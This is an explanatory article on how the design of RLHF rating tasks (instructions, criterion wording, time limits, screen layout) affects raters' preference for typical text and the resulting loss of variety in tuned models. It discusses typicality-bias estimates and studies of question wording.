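# How rater instructions, time limits and screen layout affect the preference for typical text in AI training data

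## Why raters favour typical text, and where the design of the task comes in

Chatbots begin as base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. A base model can continue a sentence in almost any style but makes a poor assistant, so developers tune it further, with human judgments as one of the main inputs. A rater (often called an annotator in the research literature) reads two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. The replies and the mark together form a preference pair, and developers collect thousands of these pairs. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

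Tuned models tend to write less varied text than the base models they came from. When asked the same open question many times, they keep giving the same few answers, which researchers call mode collapse. One explanation attributes this partly to raters' judgments. People tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to read, and tuning may turn that mild preference into a strong tendency in the model. If so, the design of the rating task has some influence on how varied the tuned model's text will be.

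### One pair, from prompt to tuned model

Suppose a prompt asks for a joke about coffee and gets two replies, both acceptable, harmless and about equally funny. One is a stock pun in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. The other is "Cold brew is just coffee that took a gap year to find itself." Both jokes appear in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, which proposed the explanation above.

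The replies that raters compare usually come from the model being trained or a closely related model. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that developers prefer such pairs because models differ in their writing habits, and judgments about one model's habits help most in training that same model. This practice also affects variety, because raters can reward an unusual joke only if the model still tells it. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, a tuned model given the coffee prompt five times tells the mugging joke every time, so a rater comparing two of those replies would have nothing to choose between.

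Before judging any text, raters read guidelines that explain what to value and how to decide. Lambert describes these guidelines as intricate and full of corner cases and priorities. A rater told to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would not be able to choose between the two coffee jokes on that basis, since both meet all three criteria.

On an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, the rater talked with the model and picked between two answers. Some early projects used an eight-point preference scale, which had no midpoint for a tie, so a rater with no real view about the jokes still had to lean one way. Developers then reduced the rating to a binary label, so even the slightest lean towards the mugging joke counted as much in training as a firm conviction. The label also records only which of the two replies the rater preferred, not whether either was any good.

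Developers next train a reward model on the collected pairs to predict which reply raters would choose. Its training data includes the texts and labels but not the raters' reasons. If raters choose the stock reply slightly more than half the time when two replies are otherwise equal, the reward model can predict the labels better by scoring familiar text slightly higher. Finally, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable, while a penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting version. Some developers skip the separate reward model and tune the language model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), but the labels still contain the same preference for familiar text.

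### The typicality hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues use the term "typicality bias" for raters' tendency to favour the more typical of two equally useful replies. They measure typicality by a base model's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text. Their typicality weight is how much this log-likelihood adds to a reply's rated value when usefulness is held fixed, and they estimate that it is above zero in real ratings.

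A small preference for familiar wording can lead a model to tell only one joke. When the task is a sum, correctness settles the choice, and a small bonus for familiar wording rarely changes which answer wins. But hundreds of coffee jokes may be about equally good, so the bonus decides between them. Tuning then amplifies the base model's existing preferences. Say the base model told the mugging joke four times as often as the gap-year joke. A bonus strong enough to square those odds would make it sixteen times as often. A stronger bonus, or a weaker penalty for drifting from the base model, would raise the ratio further, until in the limit the model told only the likeliest joke. Zhang and colleagues stress that better engineering alone would not remove the effect, because even a perfect reward model would reproduce the raters' preference.

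A rater who picks the more familiar reply will often be right. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites earlier findings that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, and that quality falls at both ends of the likelihood range. A task that simply pushed raters towards strange text would therefore lead them to choose many bad replies. The preference for typical text is a problem when two replies are equally good or nearly so.

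Researchers disagree about how much of the narrowing comes from raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning, the stage where a model imitates example answers, preserved variety and DPO reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the data used to tune an open model. Stock text in the training data can apparently introduce a pattern with little influence from anyone's preferences.

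Nik Khah and Bahreini's measurements put the biggest change earlier than Liu does. They had two families of small open models write short stories at each stage of training, then used another family's base model to measure how surprising each story was per token (a word or piece of a word). Stories from one family, Zephyr, were 24.9% less surprising after supervised fine-tuning and 24.0% less surprising after DPO. For the other family, OLMo-2, the reductions were 9.2% and 7.0%. On this measure, the stories lost their surprise before the models had learned from any preference pairs. But when surprise was measured with each family's own fully trained model, the stories kept becoming more familiar through the DPO stage, so preference training was changing something too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that collapse is not inevitable, since some combinations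 of model and dataset produce a model more varied than its target. A better rating task therefore removes one of several sources of sameness, and the gain will probably differ from project to project.

### The psychology behind the hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues took their hypothesis from older work in cognitive psychology, chiefly on mere exposure, processing fluency and schema congruity, rather than from studies of raters.

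The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like something more because one has encountered it more often. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) had 72 people see and pronounce nonsense words that he told them were Turkish. They saw each word for about two seconds at a time, some words 25 times and others never, then guessed whether each meant something good or bad. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them more often. The result held for eleven of twelve Chinese-like characters and, less clearly, for nine of twelve photographs of men. The Psychologist has since reported on a study with faces that found no effect. Liking rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so the first few had the most effect. Zajonc used this to explain why another team found no effect from repeating ordinary English words, which people had already seen thousands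 of times. Later pooled data show that liking rises and then falls as repetitions increase. A rater may therefore like the mugging joke more if they half remember it, but tire of it after judging it forty times in a week.

Processing fluency is how easy something feels to read or understand. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, proposed that ease is itself pleasant and that people attribute the pleasure to whatever they are looking at. In one experiment they describe, people saw slightly blurred pictures of everyday objects, each preceded by an outline that flashed up too briefly to notice. When the outline matched the picture, people recognised the object faster and liked the picture more. Ease also affects judgments of truth, which matters more for factual replies than for jokes. However, Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus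 Aesthetic Interest*, note a separate body of research that links liking to difficulty in processing.

Of the three ideas, schema congruity gives the hypothesis the least support. It is the fit between a thing and the mental template, or schema, that people hold for its category. Zhang and colleagues take from this literature that people accept what fits with less critical thought. But one of the two works they cite for this, Meyers-Levy and Tybout's *Schema Congruity as a Basis for Product Evaluation* (1989), ran three experiments with new products, and the results supported the prediction that people rate a moderate misfit above both a perfect fit and an extreme misfit. If so, raters should prefer the gap-year joke, which departs moderately from the template of a coffee joke. Peracchio and Tybout's *The Moderating Role of Prior Knowledge in Schema-Based Product Evaluation* (1996) found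 the advantage only among people who knew little about the product category. Gao, de Hooge and Fischer's *How Does Incongruity Perception Influence Product Evaluation?* (2020) ran five pre-registered studies and found no relation between misfit and evaluation.

These experiments differ greatly from the task of a rater comparing two chatbot replies of several paragraphs each. They used single words, characters, pictures and products, and mostly asked how much people liked them. Familiarity also differs from typicality, because a rater has usually never seen the exact reply before. But people also prefer prototypical members of a category, as researchers have found with objects, consumer goods and abstract patterns (Vogel et al., 2020). One proposed reason is that a prototype resembles all the other members and so feels familiar even at first sight. A stock joke, for example, may feel familiar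 to a rater who has never read it because it resembles many other jokes.

Rating data provide better evidence that raters favour typical text. Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings, to compare replies to the same prompt that had equal scores for correctness. The reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher score for helpfulness. This result doesn't show why raters prefer typical text. The cause matters to task designers because making difficult text easier to understand may not reduce a preference that comes from repeated exposure.

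### Where the designer can act

Whoever sets up the task controls the instructions, the time limit and the screen layout, and each affects the rater's comparison of the coffee pair at a different point.

The display determines what the rater reads. A side-by-side display puts both jokes on one screen, so the rater compares the gap-year joke only with the mugging joke. A single-reply display shows one joke to score on a scale, so the rater has to compare it with whatever coffee jokes come to mind, presumably mostly stock ones. With longer replies, the layout may also affect how much raters read. Lambert lists "prefix bias", in which the beginning of a reply disproportionately influences the choice, among the known problems of preference data. A reply that opens conventionally and turns original in its third paragraph would gain little from that paragraph. Lambert also calls interface design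 more of an art than a science, because the effect of subtle changes is not well studied.

Instructions affect what the rater counts as better. They include the guidelines and the criterion question, which is the exact question the rater answers for each item. "Which joke is better?" is vague. One rater may take it to mean the safer joke for an office party, and another the one that made them smile. Raters who share the same values can still disagree about what a word like "helpful" means, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists among the common failures of preference collection. When the question is vague, raters can fall back on which text feels easier to take in. If a guideline gives credit for a fresh angle, the gap-year joke earns credit that the mugging joke cannot.

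Instructions might also change how much raters rely on the pleasant feeling that easy reading produces. Reber and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged pictures while music played. A related word had made some of the pictures easier to process. People who were told beforehand that the music might affect their feelings no longer preferred the easier pictures, but people who were told that it might affect how easily things came to mind still did. This suggests that warning raters about pleasant feelings would reduce their preference for typical text more than warning them about easy reading. But this is a guess based on pictures of common objects, and the people in the experiment could attribute their feelings to the music, which raters can't do.

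Time affects how the rater weighs a first impression. The mugging joke is clear at once, but the gap-year joke takes a moment because the reader has to connect slow brewing with a young person's year of drifting, and a rater in a hurry may have clicked before making that connection. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that raters under time pressure may rely on rules of thumb and superficial features. A shortage of time does not necessarily strengthen the preference for the familiar, however. Antonoplis and Chen (2022), in *Four Failures to Demonstrate that Scarcity Magnifies Preference for Familiarity*, expected a shortage of time, money or goods to have that effect. Across four pre-registered studies, people preferred the familiar, but scarcity did not strengthen that preference. In one of the studies, though, the pressure was different from that of comparing two long replies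 against a clock, because participants only wrote about a memory of scarcity before rating names and nonsense syllables, which take almost no time to read.

The effect of each design choice also depends on the others. Judging whether a reply has a fresh angle takes time, and a rater with fifteen seconds and two long texts on the screen may pick the one that reads more smoothly, regardless of the guidelines.

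## Measuring how strongly raters favour typical text

A designer needs to measure the preference for typical text to tell whether new guidelines or a longer time limit weaken it. The typicality weight α measures this preference, and Zhang and colleagues show how to estimate α from ordinary rating data.

### The formula

They treat the value that ratings imply for a reply as a sum:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

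Here x is the prompt, y is the reply and r is the reward. The first term, r_true, is how useful the reply really is for the task. The second is the typicality weight times the reply's log-likelihood, where π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model assigns to the reply given the prompt. The last term, ε, is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both replies and cancels when a rater compares them.

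The Bradley–Terry model, which is standard in RLHF, sets the log odds of preferring one reply to another equal to the difference between their rewards. For two equally useful replies, that difference is α times the gap in log-likelihood. Suppose the two coffee jokes are equally good, but the mugging joke's log-likelihood under the base model is higher by one nat per token, meaning that each of its tokens gets about 2.7 times the probability, on average. With α at 0.57, the odds in favour of the mugging joke are about 1.8 to 1, so a rater picks it 64% of the time.

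### The estimate from HelpSteer

The value 0.57 comes from the ratings that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected for *HelpSteer*. One model wrote four replies to each prompt, and about 200 raters in the United States scored replies from 0 to 4 for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues used correctness as a stand-in for true usefulness and helpfulness as a stand-in for the reward. For 6,874 pairs matched on correctness, they computed each reply's average log-likelihood per token under a base model. They then fitted a logistic regression that used the difference between the two averages to predict which reply scored higher for helpfulness. The coefficient on that difference, which is the estimate of α, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

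A reply one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher score, so it won about 59% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also report a gain of 17 to 19 percentage points, but that is for a change of two standard deviations, from less typical than the rival to more typical. When they used all 28,283 pairs and added the difference in correctness as a second predictor, α fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49.

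Raters in HelpSteer scored each reply separately, and Zhang and colleagues paired the replies afterwards. Their regression requires a winner in each pair, so pairs with equal helpfulness scores were presumably excluded. Four replies to each of roughly 9,000 prompts would otherwise make more than 50,000 pairs. The 59% therefore covers only pairs whose scores differed, and typicality may have made no difference in many others. The prompts also leaned towards summarising, rewriting, classifying and extracting information, which leave little room for originality, so the weight on typicality could be larger or smaller for jokes or stories.

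Zhang and colleagues also ran a cruder check on four other datasets, which gave mixed support for a preference for typical text. They drew 2,500 pairs from each dataset and counted how often the preferred reply was also the one that a base model scored as more likely. They did not match the replies on quality because they had no separate correctness scores for most of these datasets. Across five base models, the rate was 56% to 61% for HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, but only 52% to 56% for a set of human judgments of summaries. The lowest figure, 51.6%, is too close to 50% to rule out chance with 2,500 pairs. The other two datasets gave 57% to 62%, but they are weaker evidence about human raters because GPT-4 labelled one of them and the other mixes human and machine labels.

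### From a small weight to a narrow model

Developers tune a model to maximise its average reward minus the drift penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's probabilities differ from the base model's. The best possible model under this objective has a known form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

In words, it multiplies each reply's base probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Inserting the formula for r produces the factor exp(α log π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. This combines with the π_ref already there:

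π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The noise term cancels in the rescaling. Equally useful replies have the same r_true factor, so their tuned probabilities are their base probabilities raised to the power γ and rescaled. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. In the earlier coffee example, where the odds were squared, γ is 2.

If the base model gives two equally useful replies probabilities of 60% and 40%, and β is 0.1, an α of 0.57 makes γ 6.7. The odds in favour of the first reply then rise from 1.5:1 to about 15:1, which raises its probability to 94%. The table shows its probability for other values.

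| Typicality weight | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.57 | 94% | 70% |
| α = 0.285 | 83% | 65% |
| α = 0 | 60% | 60% |

Halving raters' preference for typical text at β = 0.1 reduces the shift by only about a third, from 34 percentage points to 23. To keep the first reply below 70%, a designer would have to cut α to about 0.11, a fifth of the HelpSteer estimate. Collecting more labels would not help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that effects of this kind persist as preference data grows.

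These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to log-likelihoods averaged per token, but the derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole reply. If the reward depends on the average, the exponent for replies of n tokens is 1 + α/(βn). HelpSteer's replies averaged about 500 characters, or perhaps 120 tokens, so γ would be about 1.05 and the first reply would barely move from 60%. The measured weight would then explain very little of the narrowing in long texts. It could still matter where the choice depends on a few tokens, as with a character's name or a one-line answer. Fitting α to whole-reply log-likelihoods, using replies of equal length, would help show whether the reward depends on the average or the total.

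### How much of the preference is deserved

The estimate measures bias only if the paired replies are equally good. HelpSteer defines correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors, so two replies can have the same correctness score and still differ in clarity, length or tone.

Clarity is especially hard to separate from typicality, and raters are right to reward it. Wang and colleagues, who made the dataset, measured coherence automatically using a base model's perplexity, which is another way to express average log-likelihood, and took lower perplexity to mean more coherent text. Zhang and colleagues treat the same quantity as typicality.

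In a rough check using the HelpSteer scores, correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness (the square of their 0.8525 correlation), and all four attributes together account for 73.0%. Coherence scores therefore add almost nothing once correctness is known, which counts against clarity as the full explanation. But coherence scores are unreliable. When Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had several people rate each reply for *HelpSteer2*, the raters' initial agreement on coherence was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raters may well have responded to differences in clarity that their coherence scores missed.

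Initial agreement on correctness was higher, at 0.47, but still modest, and the original HelpSteer had only one rater per reply. Two replies with the same correctness score may therefore differ in actual correctness. If the more typical reply is usually also more accurate, it will still tend to be more accurate within pairs matched on score, which inflates α.

Length can also distort the estimate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which longer replies appear too often among the chosen ones, and an estimate that a rule favouring length reproduces about 57% of human labels in two large datasets. Likelihood picks the winner roughly as often in the datasets above, and Zhang and colleagues did not include length in their regression. Length also affects the likelihood score, because the first few tokens of a text are hard to predict and a short text has few later tokens to lower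 its average surprise. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that a story consisting only of the word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats of surprise per token, while typical stories from their base models scored about 2. They corrected this by putting the writing prompt before every story and averaging over the story's tokens only.

A designer can also prepare the pairs so that length and quality are not linked. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study that included legal writing, the better outputs tended to be longer. For 300 comparisons, the researchers regenerated the worse output so that the longer output became the shorter one, then asked the raters to judge again.

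Some of the preference for typical text is probably deserved, as a failed experiment by Nik Khah and Bahreini suggests. They wanted pairs of stories from one small model that differed in predictability but not in quality, and tried three ways to get them:

- They asked the model for a story that it would give less than a 10% probability. The stories came out no less predictable than usual.
- They raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often. This made the stories much less predictable, but one contradicted itself about whether a river still existed.
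- They picked the least and most predictable stories from an ordinary batch. Two of the four less predictable stories that they read had serious breaks in logic.

The two researchers scored eight pairs of stories without knowing which was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Eight pairs are too few for firm conclusions, but a human rater who made the same choices would not be showing a bias.

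Human writing may be a better source of good but unusual text than model output. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in passages from New Yorker fiction and from two open models. The researchers also measured how rare each expression's word sequences were in the models' training data. Rarer expressions were less likely to make sense in context in the models' passages, but rarity made no detectable difference in the human passages.

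That study also shows that rarity is a poor guide to originality. Raters called the rarest quarter of expressions creative, a label that required them to be novel and make sense, in only about 9% of judgments. A quarter of the expressions that at least one rater called creative were more common than average. One was "knowing that he wouldn't", which a writer praised for its blunt honesty. Reducing α weakens raters' preference for likely text, but does not ensure that they choose original text.

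### What better matching would need

Matching replies on overall quality instead of correctness can hide the bias. If raters give typical replies higher overall scores because they are typical, an unusual reply with the same score must be better in some other way, and the estimate of α would be too low. It is safer to match on things that an assessor can check separately, such as accuracy, completeness, length and whether the reply followed the instructions. Several people who do not take part in the main comparison should make these checks on each reply.

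*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) offers a stricter method for such checks. Three experts independently sorted 1,000 replies, ten per question, into groups of equal quality, and a pair counted as equal only if a majority vote put both replies in the same group. The experts' agreement was 0.64 on a scale like the one above. In one equal pair, both answers recommend cleaning a showerhead by soaking it in a bag of vinegar, and they differ only in presentation and optional tips. A pair like this is useful for measuring α because a preference for one answer can hardly come from the advice itself.

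In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 replies to open-ended prompts and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. With that many ratings, a researcher could use half the raters to match replies for quality and the other half to measure choices, so that one person's mood does not affect both. One of the study's results seems to conflict with the typicality hypothesis. Base-model and chat-model likelihoods tracked human ratings less closely among replies of similar quality, where typicality should act as a tiebreaker. But the researchers selected those replies by their human ratings, which leaves less variation in the ratings and would weaken the correlation even if raters did favour typical text.

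### Novelty and the choices of experts and crowds

Saakyan and colleagues found no sign that raters penalised novelty. They had GPT-5 count the novel expressions in each of two passages, divided each count by the passage's length in words, and tested whether the difference predicted which passage people chose. The first test used 450 judgments by expert writers, who compared trained writers' imitations of famous authors with language models' imitations. Each increase of one standard deviation in the novelty difference in a passage's favour multiplied the odds that an expert preferred it by 1.88. An older measure based mainly on rare word sequences also predicted the experts' choices, with an odds ratio of 1.66, but it added nothing significant once the statistical model included the novelty measure.

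The second test used 450 comparisons from a public website where visitors vote on replies by language models. The odds ratio for novelty was 1.24, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Expressions that did not fit their context made the crowd less likely to choose a passage (odds ratio 0.77) but had no detectable effect on the experts' choices. Saakyan and colleagues think this may be partly because GPT-5 was poor at finding such expressions.

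These estimates do not establish that experts value novelty more than ordinary raters do, because their uncertainty ranges overlap and the two groups judged different texts. Every pair in the expert test also set a human writer against a model, so experts who seemed to prefer novelty may partly have been preferring human writing. The results are compatible with a positive α, because raters can reward a striking metaphor and still favour familiar wording when two replies are otherwise equal. GPT-5 looked for expressions that were surprising in a good way, and the regressions did not control for the quality of the passages.

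### Whether a model judge has the same taste

A designer might hope to measure the preference cheaply by using a language model as the judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether tuning makes a model prefer predictable text. They used the two model families whose stories had become more predictable during training, and had the model from each training stage judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family. They showed every pair in both orders and controlled for length in the analysis.

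When asked which story was better, the OLMo-2 judges slightly favoured the more predictable one, but the base model already did so and training hardly changed this preference. By the end of training, the Zephyr judges slightly favoured the less predictable story. The estimated preference for predictable stories did not grow by even one percentage point in any trained judge, although growth of about five points remains possible on the pairs that differed most. The study used only ten prompts, and each pair compared stories from different training stages, so it cannot separate a preference for unpredictable stories from a preference for stories from a particular stage.

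Training had clearer effects on the judges' other choices. When asked whether a story or the same words in random order was more creative, trained judges no longer reliably chose the story, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. They also picked longer stories more often than before training. These were small models with seven billion parameters, and stronger judges may do better. Still, the absence of a preference for typical text in a model judge is poor evidence that human raters have none.

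### Measuring the preference in a new task

The same regression can compare two versions of a rating task, such as one with a short time limit and one without. The designer first uses a base model to score how predictable each reply in a pair is given the prompt, averaged over the reply's tokens. This base model should come from a different family than the model that wrote the replies, because models predict their own writing well. Repeating the analysis with a second base model, as Zhang and colleagues did, shows whether the result depends on the choice of base model.

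Next, the designer matches the replies on quality and length and randomly assigns each judgment to one version of the task. The regression is then:

log odds of choosing the first reply = b + α × (difference in likelihood) + λ × (difference in length) + q × (difference in quality) + δ × (difference in likelihood × condition)

The condition is 0 for the standard task and 1 for the new version. The constant b captures any tendency to choose whichever reply comes first. The coefficients λ and q adjust for differences in length and quality that remain after matching. The interaction term δ is the change in typicality weight from the standard task to the new version, so a negative value means that raters relied less on typicality in the new version. Each further design condition needs its own interaction term, and estimating one takes many more judgments than estimating α alone. The standard errors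 should allow for the tendency of judgments on the same prompt, or by the same rater, to resemble each other.

Random assignment makes δ easier to trust than α, because any justified part of the preference for typical text is present in both versions and largely cancels out.

However, a negative δ can also come from careless rating. Raters who click at random prefer neither typical text nor good text, so every coefficient shrinks towards zero. To detect this, the designer can include some pairs in which one reply is clearly better and add a second interaction, between quality and condition. If a shorter time limit halves both the typicality weight and the quality weight, it has only made the labels noisier. An improvement would reduce the typicality weight without changing the quality weight.

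## Choosing the question: how wording and framing change the labels

Rewording the criterion question takes almost no work, so it is a natural first change to test. Survey researchers have long known that wording affects answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) mention a standard example in which answers about cigarette advertising depend on whether the question uses "forbid" or "allow". They add that wording affects answers about opinions more than answers about facts, so it should matter more when raters choose between two coffee jokes than when they check a sum.

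Researchers who evaluate generated text rarely report the wording of their questions. *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* (Schoch, Yang and Ji, 2020) sampled 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 that used human raters, only 8 gave the question the raters answered. The experiments that vary the question, or the task around it, measured choices in a game, factual errors and hate speech, but not the preference for typical text. They indicate how easily labels change, but not whether a particular question would lower the typicality weight.

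### Changing the question in a driving game

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether changing the question changes preference labels. Participants judged a delivery van's routes across a grid rather than pieces of text. The van lost a point or two with each move, gained one for collecting a coin, gained 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants learned these values before comparing pairs of short drives, usually three moves long.

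There are two sensible ways to compare such drives. One is to count the points scored so far. The other is to work out how high the final score could still be if the van drove perfectly from then on. A van that collects a coin while heading away from its destination does well on the score so far and badly on the best final score. (The researchers call these rules partial return and regret.) An RLHF algorithm has to assume some such rule, and it may learn the wrong goals if people actually use another. The researchers tried three ways to bring people's choices into line with a chosen rule:

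- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each drive's score so far, or how far it fell short of the best possible score. Nobody told participants to use these numbers.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate the quantity and practised on example pairs with feedback. They then answered a question that named it, such as "which path has the highest score so far?"
- **Changing only the question.** The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" One group instead answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to favour the score so far. Another answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to favour the best final score.

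The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then with the change.

| Change | Score so far | Best final score |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, then judging the same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then judging a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing only the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

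Showing the numbers worked for both rules, but a developer could not do this for chatbot replies, because nobody knows a reply's true score. Training also worked for both rules in the original game, but the trained participants answered a different question from the control group, which may explain some of the gain.

The new question alone raised agreement with the score so far by about 10 percentage points, roughly half the gain from training. It had no detectable effect on agreement with the best final score. People already followed that rule in about 70% of their choices under the neutral question, so asking about "better decision-making" may have added little.

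Only nine people answered each version of the question, after the researchers removed 33 of 60 recruits for poor comprehension or inattention. The statistical tests also treated each person's 50 or so judgments as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

A follow-up with ten people per version added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. Neither new question significantly moved choices towards its intended rule, and one of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly moved choices towards a different rule. The researchers had picked the wording for the main experiment by voting among themselves, and their mixed results suggest that a designer should test a question on raters before relying on it.

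Training carried over to a new game for only one of the two rules. Participants learned a rule with the delivery van and then judged a spaceship game with different point values. Those who had learned to count the score so far kept doing so, but training in the best final score had no effect on judgments of the new game. People who had learned this harder rule had more trouble concentrating and rated their ability lower, even though they agreed with the rule more. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, and add that the control group already followed the rule so often that there was little room for improvement. If fatigue was the cause, raters may fail to apply a complicated guideline to new material even when they think it is right.

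Labels that follow the intended rule more closely do not always produce a better model. Training people to compare drives by their score so far made their labels fit that rule more closely, but the reward functions learned from those labels led to good driving less often than the control group's. The researchers traced this at least partly to a shortage of pairs in which one drive ended early. In the main experiment, both new questions led to near-perfect driving more often, even though the one about decision-making had barely changed the labels.

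The game also differs from rating text because everyone had already learned how many points each event was worth, so a new question could change only how they applied a known goal. A rater comparing two jokes has no point values to apply, so the question also has to explain what counts as a good joke. Wording might therefore matter more for text, but this experiment can't establish that.

### Asking about specific errors

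A designer can also ask about particular faults instead of overall quality. *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) compared the two approaches on 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them by language models from 2023. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error, including repetition, factual mistakes and refusing a reasonable request. Another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

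The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual mistakes and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. A designer who asks only about overall quality therefore lets raters decide how much accuracy matters, but can keep control of that decision by asking separate questions.

However, raters struggled to keep the questions separate. As a check, the researchers included some replies that the same model had written for a different request. Such a reply deserves a bad mark for relevance, but it is no more likely to be false or to contradict itself. Raters nevertheless reported more factual errors and contradictions in these replies. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first form an overall impression, which then influences their answer to every question. They think that precise instructions, several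 examples and well-trained raters would only partly solve the problem.

If a familiar style makes a good first impression, it could raise a reply's score for accuracy as well as for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues matched replies on correctness scores, so their estimate of α would then be too low, as it would be if they had matched on overall quality.

Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or in a cautious, uncertain way, then asked crowdworkers to look for errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error. In ordinary replies, crowdworkers marked factual errors 16 percentage points less often than the researchers did. The gap was 22 points for assertive replies and 5 for hesitant ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the hesitant replies than in the ordinary ones, but crowdworkers marked more.

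Assertiveness and familiarity may both make a claim easier to accept, though an assertive reply need not be typical. Tone swayed raters even when they were asked a precise question about facts, so familiarity may sway them too. Early evidence suggests that models learn such preferences. Llama 2, tuned on a large amount of human preference data, wrote more assertively than other models whose replies raters scored equally highly.

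In an appendix, Hosking and colleagues confirm that raters are subject to priming, meaning that what they have just seen or answered influences their next judgment. In the main experiment, different groups judged errors and gave overall scores, which keeps a list of errors from influencing the overall scores.

### Separating a wording effect from ordinary inconsistency

To tell whether a new question changes the labels, a designer needs to know how much they vary when the question stays the same. In one public dataset, for example, a single rater scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" answered with a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, use this case to argue that people often give ratings without having a real preference.

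They also tested small changes in wording by asking 15 people to rate, from 1 to 100, how harmful it would be to answer certain requests. Each of the two pairs contained requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was statistically significant for only one of them.

About 13% of participants (two people) changed their rating by 15 points or more on at least one pair. This is hard to reconcile with the published figures, which imply an average shift of about 26 points on one of the pairs. For the average to be that high, both people would have had to move across almost the entire scale, and nearly everyone else by just under 15 points.

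The survey also came close to testing a criterion question. For a reply about caring for elderly parents, one version asked "How much do you like this answer?" and the other asked "How much do you prefer this response?" But the reported shifts are only for the harm ratings, where the request changed and the question stayed the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues found similar effects in a larger set of existing ratings. In 17% of the 281 cases where one person had rated two differently worded requests with the same meaning, the ratings were more than 30 points apart. Two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor had average harm ratings of 80 and 65, and one person rated them 100 and 0. Some of these differences are probably ordinary inconsistency, since people can also change their rating of an identical text.

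When the researchers removed the more inconsistent raters, the majority label switched between harmful and harmless for 18.6% of requests. This is the paper's best-known figure, and it reflects a change of raters, not of wording. In simulated panels of five, labels changed for 17 requests when the panels included only the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they included only the less consistent half. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the labels stricter as well as more consistent.

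It is unclear whether the stricter labels are better. The researchers measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a topic, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. Someone who gave every privacy request nearly the same score would look consistent, even if some were much more harmful than others. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

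Removing raters could also raise or lower the typicality weight. A designer who compares two questions should therefore use the same rule for excluding raters in both groups. The designer should also show some pairs twice under each question to measure raters' ordinary inconsistency.

### Examples, hints and the order of questions

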